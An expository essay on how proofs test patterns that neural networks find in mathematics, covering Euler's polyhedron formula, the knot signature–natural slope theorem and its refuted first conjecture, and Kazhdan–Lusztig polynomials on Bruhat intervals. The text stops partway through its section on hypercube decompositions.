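# Mathematical proof as a test of patterns found by machine learning

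## What a proof settles about a pattern found by machine learning

Machine learning fits a computer program to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. Mathematicians use it to look for relations among objects, such as knots, permutations and equations, that they can compute in large numbers but cannot survey by eye. In an early case, Davies, Veličković and colleagues used trained models to reach a theorem linking a knot's geometry to one of its algebraic quantities, as well as a new conjecture in the theory of symmetry (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021). Other groups have since used trained models to find more relations. Some now have proofs, others are still open, and at least one, which fitted several large datasets, turned out to be false.

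Proof is a stricter test than most outputs of a trained model allow. Checking a proof requires the definitions and the rules of inference, but no prior familiarity with the idea. However, a proof certifies only one exact statement, and there is usually more to certify about the pattern.

### Training and held-out accuracy

The models in these cases are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, from a few hundred to many billions of them, and training is the process of setting those numbers. Researchers start with a table of inputs and their correct outputs. They run the network on the inputs, measure how far its outputs are from the correct ones, shift each adjustable number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this many times. They are trying to minimize the average error, E[L(f̂(X), Y)], where f̂ is the function the network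 computes, L measures the error on one example, and the pairs (X, Y) all come from a single source, called the training distribution.

A network could do well on its table by memorizing it, so researchers hold part of the table back for testing. *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer* (Buzzard, 2025) gives 90 per cent for training and 10 per cent for testing as a typical split. Because the held-out examples come from the same source as the rest, a high score on them is good evidence only of accuracy on further examples from that source. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025) makes the same point about weather models, where a good record on old data supports trust in new forecasts only if forecasters have reason to think the new conditions resemble the tested ones in the respects that matter.

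In mathematics that resemblance is hard to judge. Changing one pixel of a photograph does not change whether it shows a bicycle, but a small change to an equation can matter much more, as the mathematician Geordie Williamson has observed. Buzzard gives the example of y² = x³ + 37 and y² = x³ + 38. A complete understanding of the fractional solutions of the first does not help at all with the second.

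### A pattern that holds in every sample and fails in general

Davies and colleagues explain their method with a relation that Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century. In a convex solid with flat faces, the numbers of vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F) satisfy V − E + F = 2. A solid is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A cube, for example, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A network could be trained on a table of a million such solids to predict the number of faces from the number of vertices, the number of edges, the volume and the surface area. A well-trained network would learn to ignore volume and area and compute F = E − V + 2, and its predictions for solids held out of training would be perfect.

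The formula V − E + F = 2 holds for every solid in the table, but not for every flat-faced solid. A square picture frame, made from four lengths of wood with mitred corners, has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Someone who had seen only the table might still propose the formula for all flat-faced solids as a conjecture, a precise statement that people believe but have not proved. Adding more convex solids to the table would not reveal the error, because the formula holds for all of them.

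The repaired conjecture, that V − E + F = 2 for every *convex* solid, is true. A standard proof starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This lowers F by one, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat figure. Drawing diagonals until every face is a triangle does not change the total, because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. Removing triangles from the rim in a suitable order does not change it either, because each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one vertex, two edges and one face. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The proof covers even convex solids that nobody has drawn. It also shows which step fails for the frame, whose surface has a hole through it and cannot be flattened after losing a single face.

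The result depends on what counts as a face. Ignoring the mitre lines and treating the front and back of the frame each as a single ring-shaped face gives 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces. Since 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, the relation seems to hold. But the exact definition of a face rules out faces with holes, and the relation can't be proved or refuted until that definition is fixed.

### Four things that can need checking

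A finding of this sort has four parts, and each can be right while another is wrong:

1. The regularity in the data. In the table, V − E + F came to 2 every time.
2. The general statement that someone draws from it, here that V − E + F = 2 for every convex solid.
3. The account of what the model computes, for instance that the network really works out E − V + 2.
4. The worth of the new concept, in this case the quantity V − E + F.

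A proof establishes that the general statement is true, but not that the data are free of miscounts. A theorem can also be true but too weak to explain the pattern in the data. For example, mathematicians can prove that V − E + F is even for any flat-faced solid whose surface never touches itself, including solids with a hole, such as a picture frame. That theorem alone would not explain why every solid in the table gave exactly 2.

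Proving Euler's relation does not show whether a network uses it. Suppose the table had contained only prisms, solids with two matching ends of n sides each. A prism has 2n vertices, 3n edges and n + 2 faces, so its number of faces equals both E − V + 2, which is Euler's relation, and V/2 + 2. A network that used the second formula would be correct on every held-out prism. For a square pyramid, which has 5 vertices, 8 edges and 5 faces, it would output 4.5, while Euler's relation gives the correct answer, 5.

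One could find out which rule a network this small had learned. Davies and colleagues used an attribution technique that scores each input's contribution to a prediction by taking the derivative of the output with respect to that input. For the halving network, the derivatives would be ½ for vertices and 0 for edges, whereas Euler's relation would give −1 and 1. For a complicated function of many inputs, the derivatives shift from one example to the next and serve as hints about which inputs matter. The network's internal units are even harder to interpret. According to *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), nobody can directly evaluate how these units relate to the things the network models, or whether they relate to them at all, so any answer has to come from separate theoretical or experimental work.

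A proof does not establish that a concept is interesting or deep. The relation 17V − 17E + 17F = 34 is as provable as Euler's, but no one has given it a name. V − E + F became useful beyond the original theorem because it equals 0 on the picture frame and on any other solid with a single hole through it, so a number that first looked like a constant became a way of counting holes. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) holds that judgments about what is interesting or deep stay with people and depend on taste, experience and the culture of the field. Whether they always will is debatable.

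### Why a proof does not rest on familiarity

A fully written-out proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem, or follows from previous lines by a fixed rule. One such rule, modus ponens, permits the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A checker compares the step with the rule in the same way whether B is a textbook fact or a statement about newly defined objects.

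A proof assistant is software that does this comparing. Mathematicians write their definitions, statement and proof in a formal language, currently most often associated with Lean, and the program accepts or rejects every step. Expanding (x + y)³ straight from the axioms of algebra takes a surprisingly long series of reorderings and regroupings, and Buzzard describes helper programs, called tactics, that reduce such a series to one line. Trained models now write much of this material too. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the model explores and proposes, and Lean's small core, the kernel, does the checking. How far to trust the result depends a good deal on whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind, as the ring-shaped faces suggest.

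*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) uses a thought experiment to distinguish a checked proof from a good track record. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map in the plane. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to work through. Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that has learned to judge such cases from examples, has never made an error in testing, and passes all 1,834 in a minute. They grant that this would give strong inductive grounds for belief, but deny that it would be mathematical knowledge, since no one could say what procedure the network had followed. If an equally opaque model stored a full proof, however, and a transparent checker checked every inference, they think mathematicians would know the theorem, even if the proof were too long for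 any human to read.

Not everyone accepts the last step. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that trust in a computer proof rests on the empirical premise that carefully written programs are reliable, and that the four-colour theorem had therefore become something like an experimental result. Duede and Davey side with Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who recalls having proved a lemma uses it without adding "my memory is reliable" to the list of assumptions. The two sides disagree about what kind of knowledge the checker provides, but neither view depends on whether anyone had seen the idea before.

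A proof can overturn a belief no matter how long people have held it. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance one apart. Eighty years later, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by using ideas from algebraic number theory to construct an infinite family of arrangements that exceed the limit. Moradifam recounts how mathematicians then checked and digested the argument.

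Asking people whether a label fits a pattern is a very different test from proof. Researchers who study language models often take a pattern in a model's internal activity, collect the passages of text that trigger it, and ask a judge whether a label such as "legal language" describes them. The judge must already have the concept. If nobody has a word for a distinction, the judge will tend to dismiss it as noise or give it the nearest familiar label. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, cite the philosopher Florian Boge's observation that in the few cases where scientists do seem to have identified concepts inside a network, the phenomena were toy ones that they already knew how to describe. A conference abstract, *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity*, identifies a related circularity in which putting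 a model's output into scientific terms requires theoretical assumptions about the domain that the model was supposed to help scientists understand.

### Discovery and justification

Hans Reichenbach in 1938, and Karl Popper after him, distinguished how someone arrives at a hypothesis (the context of discovery) from the grounds for accepting it (the context of justification). A hypothesis that comes from a dream or a misprint can be as well supported by evidence as any other.

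Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies this to neural networks. Philosophers had worried that trained networks are opaque, because anyone can inspect a network's adjustable numbers but nobody can read off from them the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Duede agrees that this is serious when someone presents a network's output as a finding in its own right, as in a medical diagnosis, because the reasons for the finding are then inside the network, where no one can evaluate them. But researchers can also use the output just to decide where to look. If they then establish the resulting claim by other means, its support doesn't depend on the network, and the opacity does no harm.

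The knot theorem is the clearest example, since its proof does not use a neural network. The researchers did use attribution to find which inputs mattered, and a critic might say that this was interpreting the model. Duede answers that attribution scored the inputs, which were never opaque, and that testing combinations of inputs one by one would have found the same ones more slowly. This answer seems right, at least for the theorem.

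Duede's other example comes from seismology, where there is no proof to check the pattern. A network with 13,451 parameters had predicted where aftershocks follow large earthquakes, and in Duede's view this gave scientists good reason to consider adding certain known physical quantities to their theory. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, had already reached similar accuracy with 2 parameters. Their model scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, and 0.86 when they replaced stress with measured distance and the average slip of the main earthquake. The network's success was therefore weaker evidence for any particular stress quantity than it must have seemed, and reaching that accuracy did not require a large, opaque model.

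The most serious objection to Duede is that opacity can cause harm before anyone gets to justification. Duede holds that good performance on held-out data is enough to make an idea worth pursuing. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues think this is on the right track but incomplete. They measure how worthwhile an idea is to pursue by its expected intellectual gain minus its expected practical cost. But a network may owe its accuracy to a shortcut, or to a sample unlike the cases of interest, which makes the idea look more plausible than it is. They call this risk "spurious plausibility", and an opaque network makes the shortcut hard to spot. The prism network's perfect score, for example, would lead mathematicians to try to prove that F = V/2 + 2. Rathkopf adds that discovery and justification were never so separate in practice. The developers of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes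 of proteins, had theoretical grounds for expecting it to be reliable before any large-scale validation, and those grounds were part of why it seemed worth building.

For mathematics, the objection narrows Duede's claim but does not overturn it. A bad hint can waste a great deal of effort, mostly that of the specialists who attempt the proof, since Davies and colleagues could train each of their models within several hours on a machine with one graphics processor. But a bad hint cannot produce a false theorem. Anyone trying to prove F = V/2 + 2, for example, would have to stop on finding that a square pyramid has five vertices and five faces. In the empirical sciences, the independent test is usually another sample, which has much the same limits as the first. And when researchers ask what a network itself represents, the opaque network is the object of study, so they have no independent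 source of justification.

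## Knots: a predicted link between signature and shape

In mathematics a knot is a closed loop in space, like a piece of string with its ends glued together. Two knots are the same if one can be moved into the other without cutting the string. Since a knot can be drawn in infinitely many ways, topologists tell knots apart by computing invariants, quantities that are the same for every drawing of a knot. Some invariants come from algebra and others from geometry, and mathematicians knew of very few connections between them. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant from geometric ones, which led them to a conjecture, its refutation and two theorems.

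### The signature and the cusp

The algebraic invariant was the signature, written σ. Every knot is the edge of some two-sided surface. To compute the signature, mathematicians choose a set of basic loops on this surface and record in a matrix V how many times each loop winds around a copy of each loop pushed slightly off the surface. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of V + Vᵀ minus the number of negative ones. For the right-handed trefoil, the simplest knot that cannot be undone, V + Vᵀ has rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2). Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so σ = −2. The signature of a knot is always even, and it changes sign when the knot is replaced by its mirror image.

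The geometric invariants describe the space left after removing the knot. For most knots, this space has a hyperbolic geometry, with the same negative curvature everywhere. Each of these knots has only one such geometry, so its lengths and total volume are invariants. These knots are called hyperbolic, and they include all but 32 of the 1,701,936 knots that can be drawn with 16 crossings or fewer, according to Craven, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants*.

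Close to the missing knot, the hyperbolic space narrows into an infinitely long tube, the cusp. Its cross-sections are tori, doughnut-shaped surfaces, but with the flat geometry of a sheet of paper. To get a standard size, geometers expand the cusp until it touches itself and then measure the torus at its boundary. On this torus, the meridian is a loop that goes once around the strand of the knot, and the longitude is a loop that runs once along the knot with no net winding around it. Unrolling the torus onto a plane turns each loop into a displacement, written as a complex number: μ for the meridian and λ for the longitude. Rotating the plane so that λ is real leaves three real numbers to describe the cusp: λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ.

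### Training and attribution

The researchers used the program SnapPy to compute invariants for the census of about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and for about a million random knot diagrams with 80 crossings each. The network, which had three hidden layers of 300 units, took about a dozen geometric invariants of a knot as input and predicted the knot's signature from a list of possible values.

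The model predicted the signature correctly for 78 per cent of the knots held out of training, against a baseline of 25 per cent. It was never off by more than 2, and since signatures are even, every wrong prediction was a neighbouring value. Nobody had known that the signature was related to hyperbolic geometry.

To find out which inputs the network relied on, the researchers averaged each input's attribution score over the data:

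rᵢ = (1/|𝒳|) · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Here L is the network's error on one knot, xᵢ is the i-th input, and the sum runs over all the knots in the data set 𝒳. Over ten retrainings, the three numbers that describe the cusp stood out from the other inputs. A new network given only these three did as well as the original.

At this point the researchers had a short list of relevant quantities, but no formula.

### Natural slope

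The formula came from the mathematicians, who combined the three numbers into a new invariant:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ·Re(μ)/|μ|²

They called it the natural slope. A straight path that leaves the meridian at a right angle and crosses the flat torus eventually meets the meridian again, having gone once along the longitude minus some multiple of the meridian. That multiple is the natural slope, and it need not be a whole number.

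For example, one of the two mirror images of 6₁, the first six-crossing knot in the standard tables, has λ ≈ 3.928 and μ ≈ −0.724 + 1.016i. This gives |μ|² ≈ 1.556, so the slope is 3.928 × (−0.724) / 1.556 ≈ −1.83. The signature of 6₁ is 0. The table compares 6₁ with three other knots. The last is the (−2, 3, 7) pretzel knot, which has three twisted columns of 2, 3 and 7 crossings, the first twisted the opposite way from the others.

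| Knot | Volume | Slope | 2σ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4₁ (figure-eight) | 2.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5₂ | 2.83 | −2.49 | −4 | 1.51 |
| 6₁ | 3.16 | −1.83 | 0 | 1.83 |
| (−2, 3, 7) pretzel | 2.83 | −18.22 | −16 | 2.22 |

The slope is close to twice the signature in every row. Volume alone does not determine the signature, since 5₂ and the pretzel knot have the same volume but very different signatures.

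Because 2σ is always a multiple of 4, rounding the slope to the nearest multiple of 4 gives a crude guess at it. This works for the first three knots. For the pretzel knot it gives −20 instead of −16, so the guessed signature is off by 2, as the network's was. Davies and colleagues plotted signature against slope and saw a clear linear trend. A linear model that used only the slope got 78 per cent of held-out knots right, as many as the full network.

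### A conjecture that held for millions of knots

The gap between 2σ and the slope is not zero, so the conjecture had to allow for an error. The first version let the error grow with the volume. It proposed that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁·vol(K) + c₂

This conjecture agreed with several large data sets from different sources, but it is false. Lackenby (2022), in *The Signature and Natural Slope of Hyperbolic Knots*, describes it as "verified in millions of cases, and then eventually disproved".

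The mathematicians suspected that certain braids would produce counterexamples to the conjecture. A braid is a set of strands that twist around one another, and joining its top ends to its bottom ends produces a knot or several linked loops. The researchers generated 35,870 knots from braids with four, five and six strands, each with a block of twists repeated up to ten times. They describe these knots as not generic in any sense, since they built them to disprove the conjecture.

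An infinite family shows what goes wrong. Take a knot in which three strands run side by side in the same direction, and give those strands q full twists. As q grows, three things happen:

- The slope goes to minus infinity like −9q. Each full twist on n parallel strands shifts it by −n².
- Twice the signature goes like −8q. Each full twist shifts it by −n² if n is even, but only by −(n² − 1) if n is odd.
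- The volume stays below a fixed limit, however many twists there are.

The gap therefore grows like q while the right-hand side of the conjecture stays bounded. For large enough q, the inequality fails, whatever c₁ and c₂ are.

The data had not revealed this because a counterexample needs a long run of identical twists. One full twist on three strands takes six crossings, so a 16-crossing diagram has room for at most two. A random diagram with 80 crossings has room for more, but a long run is very unlikely to occur by chance. If, for example, c₁ = 1, c₂ = 5 and the volume in the family never exceeds 10, the gap has to reach about 15 before the inequality fails, which takes roughly 90 crossings of pure twisting.

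Even a table full of awkward braids could not strictly have refuted the conjecture, which only said that *some* constants work. Any finite table of knots satisfies it if the constants are large enough. Such a table could show the required constants growing, but the refutation needed an argument about an infinite family of knots. Euler's formula is easier to refute, because a single polyhedron shaped like a picture frame is enough.

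### The repaired statements

Twisting leaves a trace in the geometry. In the family above, a closed path around which the strands twist becomes shorter and shorter as q grows. Half the length of the shortest closed geodesic (a loop that is as straight as possible everywhere) is essentially the injectivity radius, inj(K). It was also one of the next most important inputs by the attribution scores. The repaired inequality includes it. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

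|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c·vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³

Alex Davies, András Juhász, Marc Lackenby and Nenad Tomašev proved this in a companion paper, *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021, published in a journal in 2024). In the twisted family, the shortest geodesic has length roughly 1/q², so inj(K)⁻³ grows like q⁶. The gap grows only like q, so it stays well within the theorem's bound.

A second theorem in the same paper avoids this waste. Its upper bound is a linear function of the volume, as in the original conjecture, but the theorem first corrects the slope for each short geodesic that links the knot an odd number of times. Geodesics with even linking need no correction. This fits the arithmetic of the twists, where n² − 1 replaces n² only when n is odd.

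The philosopher Imre Lakatos described similar responses to counterexamples. His *Proofs and Refutations* retells the history of Euler's formula as a classroom argument in which pupils keep producing solids that break the formula. Some pupils redefine "polyhedron" to exclude the offending solid, and others restrict the formula to a class of solids that seems safe. Lakatos preferred a third response, which is to find the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks and make that step a condition of the theorem. Restricting the knot conjecture to knots without long twists would have been the second response. The refined theorem is much closer to the third, because it keeps every hyperbolic knot and incorporates the exact feature that caused the failure.

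However, the order of events was different. Lakatos's classroom starts with a proof, and the counterexamples show which part of it is faulty. The first knot conjecture had only data behind it and no proof to examine, so the mathematicians had to use the geometry of the counterexamples to work out what was missing.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on a formula that Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland published in 1978. The usual definition of the signature needs a two-sided surface, but their formula works for any surface F with the knot as its edge, including one-sided surfaces such as a Möbius band:

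σ(K) = sign(G_F) + e(F)/2

The entries of the matrix G_F are linking numbers between loops on the surface, and sign(G_F) is the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. The number e(F) measures how the surface twists along its edge, and equals the negative of the linking number of the knot with a parallel copy of itself drawn on the surface.

The right-handed trefoil is the edge of a Möbius band with three half-twists. The band has one basic loop, so G_F is a single number, 3, and sign(G_F) = 1. A parallel copy of the knot on the band links it 6 times, so e(F) = −6. The formula gives σ = 1 − 3 = −2, as before. *The Gordon-Litherland pairing and its many applications* (2025) uses the same pairing to show that the knot made from two strands with m crossings has signature −m + 1.

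Now let b be the number of basic loops on F. A matrix of size b has at most b eigenvalues, so sign(G_F) lies between −b and b. Doubling the formula gives

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ 2b + |e(F) − slope(K)|

To prove the theorem, it is therefore enough to find a surface that has few basic loops and whose edge crosses the cusp torus almost at right angles to the meridian, so that e(F) is close to the slope. Since e(F) must be an even whole number, it can't always equal the slope, but it can come within 1 of it.

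The remaining step is to bound b in terms of the volume and the injectivity radius. Small balls with radius comparable to inj(K) fill the space outside the cusp. Each ball has a volume of about inj(K)³, so there are at most about vol(K)/inj(K)³ of them. The centres of the balls serve as the corners of tetrahedra that divide up the space, and the number of tetrahedra is proportional to the number of balls. The surface can then be chosen to meet each tetrahedron in at most one triangle or one four-sided piece. The number of basic loops in the surface is at most proportional to the number of pieces, so b is at most a constant times vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³.

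This also explains the role of odd linking. A loop that links the knot an odd number of times must cross every surface that has the knot as its edge. If the loop is a very short geodesic, with a long thin tube of space around it, the surface must pass through the tube and may become complicated there. The surface can avoid a geodesic that links the knot an even number of times.

### What the theorem leaves uncertified

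The theorem covers every hyperbolic knot, including those with too many crossings for any computer to tabulate. Of the four things that can need checking, the proof settles the general statement but not the accuracy of the data. For example, SnapPy failed to compute the injectivity radius for 5.2 per cent of the knots in the census, and the proof does not show whether it computed the others correctly.

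The theorem does not explain the 78 per cent accuracy either. Davies and colleagues found from their data that c must be at least 0.23392, and they thought it reasonable to conjecture that it is at most 0.3. But even with c = 0.3, a knot with volume 20 and injectivity radius 0.5 could have a gap of up to 0.3 × 20 / 0.125 = 48, so dozens of signatures would fit. The agreement in the data is much closer than the theorem requires, and why typical knots agree so closely is a separate question.

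The theorem also does not show what the network computes, just as Euler's relation would not have shown which formula the prism network used. The slope alone gives the same accuracy, which is good evidence that the network had found nothing more, but this evidence concerns only performance on those knots.

A later experiment used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single number. This network depended mainly on the real part of μ, whereas attribution on the original network had ranked the imaginary part highest. In separate tests, the real part alone gave 65.0 per cent accuracy and the imaginary part alone gave 43.8 per cent. The experiment also produced a formula that leaves out the imaginary part and is still 77.8 per cent accurate. Evidently, several different rules can work about equally well on these knots, and the theorem does not show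 which one a given network uses.

### Is natural slope worth having?

The best evidence that natural slope is a useful concept comes from Dehn surgery, a standard way of making new three-dimensional spaces. The surgery removes a tube around the knot and glues it back so that a different curve, p meridians plus q longitudes, bounds a disc inside the tube. The fraction p/q labels the resulting space. For a hyperbolic knot, all but finitely many choices of p/q produce another hyperbolic space, and topologists want to identify the exceptions.

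Ian Agol and Lackenby independently proved that the new space is hyperbolic whenever the chosen curve has length greater than 6 on the cusp torus. The curve's length is |pμ + qλ|, which is at least |μ|·|p + q·slope(K)|, and |μ| is at least 1. An exceptional fraction p/q therefore lies within 6/|q| of −slope(K). For the (−2, 3, 7) pretzel knot, −slope(K) is about 18.2. Apart from the trivial surgery that gives back ordinary space, its exceptional fractions are 16, 17, 18, 37/2, 19 and 20.

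So natural slope locates the exceptional surgeries directly, by a short argument that could have been made without machine learning. The theorem shows that the signature, which comes from pure algebra, must also roughly locate them. In the example, −2σ is 16, the smallest of the exceptions.

The second application is to four dimensions. Ordinary space can be treated as the boundary of a four-dimensional half-space, and the 4-ball genus g₄(K) is the smallest number of holes in a surface in that half-space with the knot as its edge. Lackenby uses a bound that Kunio Murasugi proved in 1965, g₄(K) ≥ |σ(K)|/2. Together with the theorem it gives

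g₄(K) ≥ |slope(K)|/4 − (c/4)·vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³

This bound is a poor tool for calculation, because anyone who has the knot can easily compute its signature and use Murasugi's bound, which is stronger. It is interesting because it shows that measurements on a flat torus in three dimensions constrain surfaces in four dimensions. That is a decent reason to study natural slope, though Dehn surgery is the better one.

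### Did it take a neural network?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) thought the role of machine learning had been badly oversold. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, he divides the knot project into eleven steps, from choosing the invariants to proving the theorem, and finds machine learning in only two of them. The network showed that the signature was predictable, and attribution reduced the inputs to three. People defined the slope, drew the plot, formulated both conjectures, thought of the braids and wrote the proof. Davis also points out that the programs used to compute the invariants were probably more sophisticated than the network.

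Davis also saw no reason to use a deep network with 200,000 parameters for this problem and thought that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. Deep networks do best with images or text, where there are thousands of low-level inputs and no simple rule connects them to the answer. The knot problem had a dozen inputs, three of which mattered, and nearly three million examples.

Later results support Davis on the size of the network. The Kolmogorov–Arnold network reached 81.6 per cent accuracy with about 200 parameters, and a laboratory at Georgia Tech then got 80 per cent from an ordinary network with 60 parameters. Lackenby's *Using machine learning to formulate mathematical conjectures* (2023) describes the method as "fairly simple supervised learning".

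The relation is not linear in the quantities the mathematicians started with. It involves the ratio λ·Re(μ)/|μ|², which a linear fit to the raw inputs might not reveal. A linear model would have been enough if someone had already thought of the slope, but nobody had. A flexible model can detect that a relation exists before anyone knows its form. The University of Oxford similarly argues that there are so many knot invariants that progress would have been difficult without a method that detects non-linear relations. The attribution scores were useful a second time, since both the injectivity radius and the short geodesics in the repaired theorems were among the highly ranked inputs.

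This answers part of the criticism. It justifies using some flexible method of prediction, and in 2021 a neural network was a convenient one. It does not show that the method had to be *deep*, and Davis had explicitly allowed for other tools, such as support vector machines, that can also fit curves. On the knot result Davis was mostly right. (Davis gave the network more credit in the other half of the Nature paper, on representation theory.)

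*Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) concludes that deep learning helps most with the intuitive parts of the work, such as spotting patterns and deciding where counterexamples might lie. In the knot case, the network helped spot the pattern, but the mathematicians found the counterexamples by knowing where random data would be sparse.

### Correlations without a theorem

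Automated searches have so far produced correlations more readily than theorems. Craven and colleagues trained networks on nearly 200,000 combinations of invariants, each time using one to three invariants to predict another. Most of the strong results involved only one input.

In one of the strangest results, the networks predicted the length of the longitude from an integer called τ with 87 per cent accuracy (one minus the average relative error). τ comes from a theory that attaches vector spaces to a knot and has no known connection with hyperbolic geometry. The networks weren't really necessary, because guessing the average length for each value of τ did equally well. In the data, the longitude has an average length of 15.1 when τ is 0 and 37.7 when τ is 6.

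Craven and colleagues knew of no result that explains this. They proposed a rough formula for a related correlation, between the longitude's length and the Jones polynomial, an algebraic invariant discovered in 1984. They also listed the formula's problems. One is that it should imply a similar formula for the meridian, which their experiments had not found. They also warned that relations between invariants can depend crucially on the choice of knots. Their largest data set was the same census of knots with up to 16 crossings in which the false conjecture about slope and volume had looked true.

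## Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials: from a network's clues to a proved conjecture

The other half of the paper by Davies and colleagues started from a conjecture that was almost forty years old. In the knot project, by contrast, nobody had suspected a link between signature and shape before a network found one. George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer had independently proposed in the 1980s that a certain kind of unlabelled graph determines a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, but nobody knew how to calculate the polynomial from the graph. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph, and studying the network led them to a formula. They proved one form of the formula and conjectured a stronger one. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of Lusztig and Dyer's conjecture. The stronger formula is a separate statement and appears to be still open.

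### Permutations and their graph

A permutation of 0, 1, 2 and 3 is an arrangement of those numbers, such as 2031. The 24 permutations of these four numbers make up the symmetric group S₄, and the 362,880 permutations of nine numbers make up S₉. The length of a permutation is the number of pairs in which the larger number is to the left of the smaller one. The length of 2031 is 3 because it has the pairs 2 and 0, 2 and 1, and 3 and 1.

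The Bruhat graph has one vertex for each permutation and an edge between any two that differ by swapping two entries. Longer permutations are higher in the graph. If an upward path leads from x to y, then x is below y in the Bruhat order. The Bruhat interval [x, y] consists of every permutation on such a path, with all the edges among them. The length of the interval is the length of y minus the length of x.

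For example, the interval from 0213 to 2301 has length 3 and contains ten permutations:

| Length | Permutations |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2301 |
| 3 | 2031, 0321, 1302, 2103 |
| 2 | 2013, 0231, 0312, 1203 |
| 1 | 0213 |

The bottom vertex has an edge to each of the four vertices above it, and the top vertex has an edge to each of the four below it. The eight middle vertices form a ring: 2013, 2031, 0231, 0321, 0312, 1302, 1203, 2103 and back to 2013. Blundell, Buesing and colleagues call this graph the 4-crown in *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2022).

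### The polynomials and the conjecture

In 1979 David Kazhdan and Lusztig attached a polynomial Pₓ,ᵧ in a variable q to every such pair x and y. The polynomials come from representation theory, the study of how symmetries act by matrices. Its basic objects, the irreducible representations, are like pure frequencies in sound. In several important cases, Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials govern their structure. The polynomials also describe the singular points of geometric spaces called Schubert varieties.

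The usual calculation starts from the identity permutation (0123 in S₄) and works outward one neighbouring swap at a time. Each step may need polynomials from earlier steps, including ones for pairs outside the interval [x, y]. A computer can produce billions of polynomials this way, but the procedure gives little idea of what each one depends on.

The polynomial is 1 exactly when every vertex of the interval's graph has the same number of edges. In the 4-crown, the bottom vertex has four edges and the middle ones have three, so the polynomial cannot be 1, and it is 1 + q. The interval from 1032 to 3120 contains different permutations, but its graph is also the 4-crown and its polynomial is also 1 + q.

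Lusztig and Dyer's combinatorial invariance conjecture is that two Bruhat intervals have the same Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial whenever their graphs match without the labels. The conjecture covers all Coxeter groups, a family of groups generated by reflections. The family includes the symmetric groups, where the reflections are the swaps, and H₃, the group of symmetries of the icosahedron.

The mathematician Christian Gaetz, who later proved parts of the conjecture, finds it surprising that a graph alone could determine so much geometric information. In the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*, he says it is "really unclear" how it could.

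### Predicting the polynomial without labels

Davies and colleagues trained a message-passing network on 24,322 interval graphs from S₉. Each vertex in such a network holds a list of numbers, which it updates in every round using its neighbours' lists. After a few rounds, the network combines all the lists into a prediction. Renumbering the vertices doesn't change the prediction, so the network learns a function of the unlabelled graph, as the conjecture requires.

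The network predicted the polynomials with reasonably high accuracy, which was encouraging but weak evidence for the conjecture. A counterexample would be two identical graphs with different polynomials. The network would give the same answer for both, so it would get at least one wrong, but that error would look like any other. The accuracy did suggest that a usable rule might exist for typical intervals.

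The researchers then tried different inputs. The network became considerably more accurate when they gave it a particular subgraph from earlier work, so they suspected that this subgraph might be enough to determine the polynomial.

The useful clue came from attribution, the same kind of scoring used in the knot project. For each interval, the researchers extracted the salient subgraph, the part of the graph that mattered most to the prediction, and identified the swap each of its edges represented. In S_N, swaps involving the first or last index, (0, i) or (i, N − 1), appeared more often than expected by chance. Davies and colleagues call these extremal reflections. Swaps of neighbours, (i, i + 1), appeared less often. The pattern held over ten retrainings.

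It was not obvious why extremal reflections should matter. The network had been trained without the edge labels and could not have inferred them from the graph. In the 4-crown, for instance, a quarter-turn of the ring carries each of the four bottom edges to the next, so the graph does not show which of them move the 0. In larger intervals, extremal edges presumably tend to occupy recognizable places, and the network had learned to rely on those places.

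This problem suits a deep network better than the knot problem did. The input is a large graph, with no short list of quantities to try one by one. That is closer to the kind of problem for which Davis thought deep learning was worth using. Blundell and colleagues also say the attribution results led them directly to their formula.

### Hypercube decompositions

The clue suggested separating the edges that move 0 from those that don't. The set of permutations in [x, y] that have 0 in the same position as x does becomes an interval in the next smaller symmetric group when the 0 is deleted from each. The edges that lead out of this set are exactly the ones that swap 0 with another number, and the mathematicians noticed that these edges fit together into squares, cubes and higher-dimensional hypercubes.

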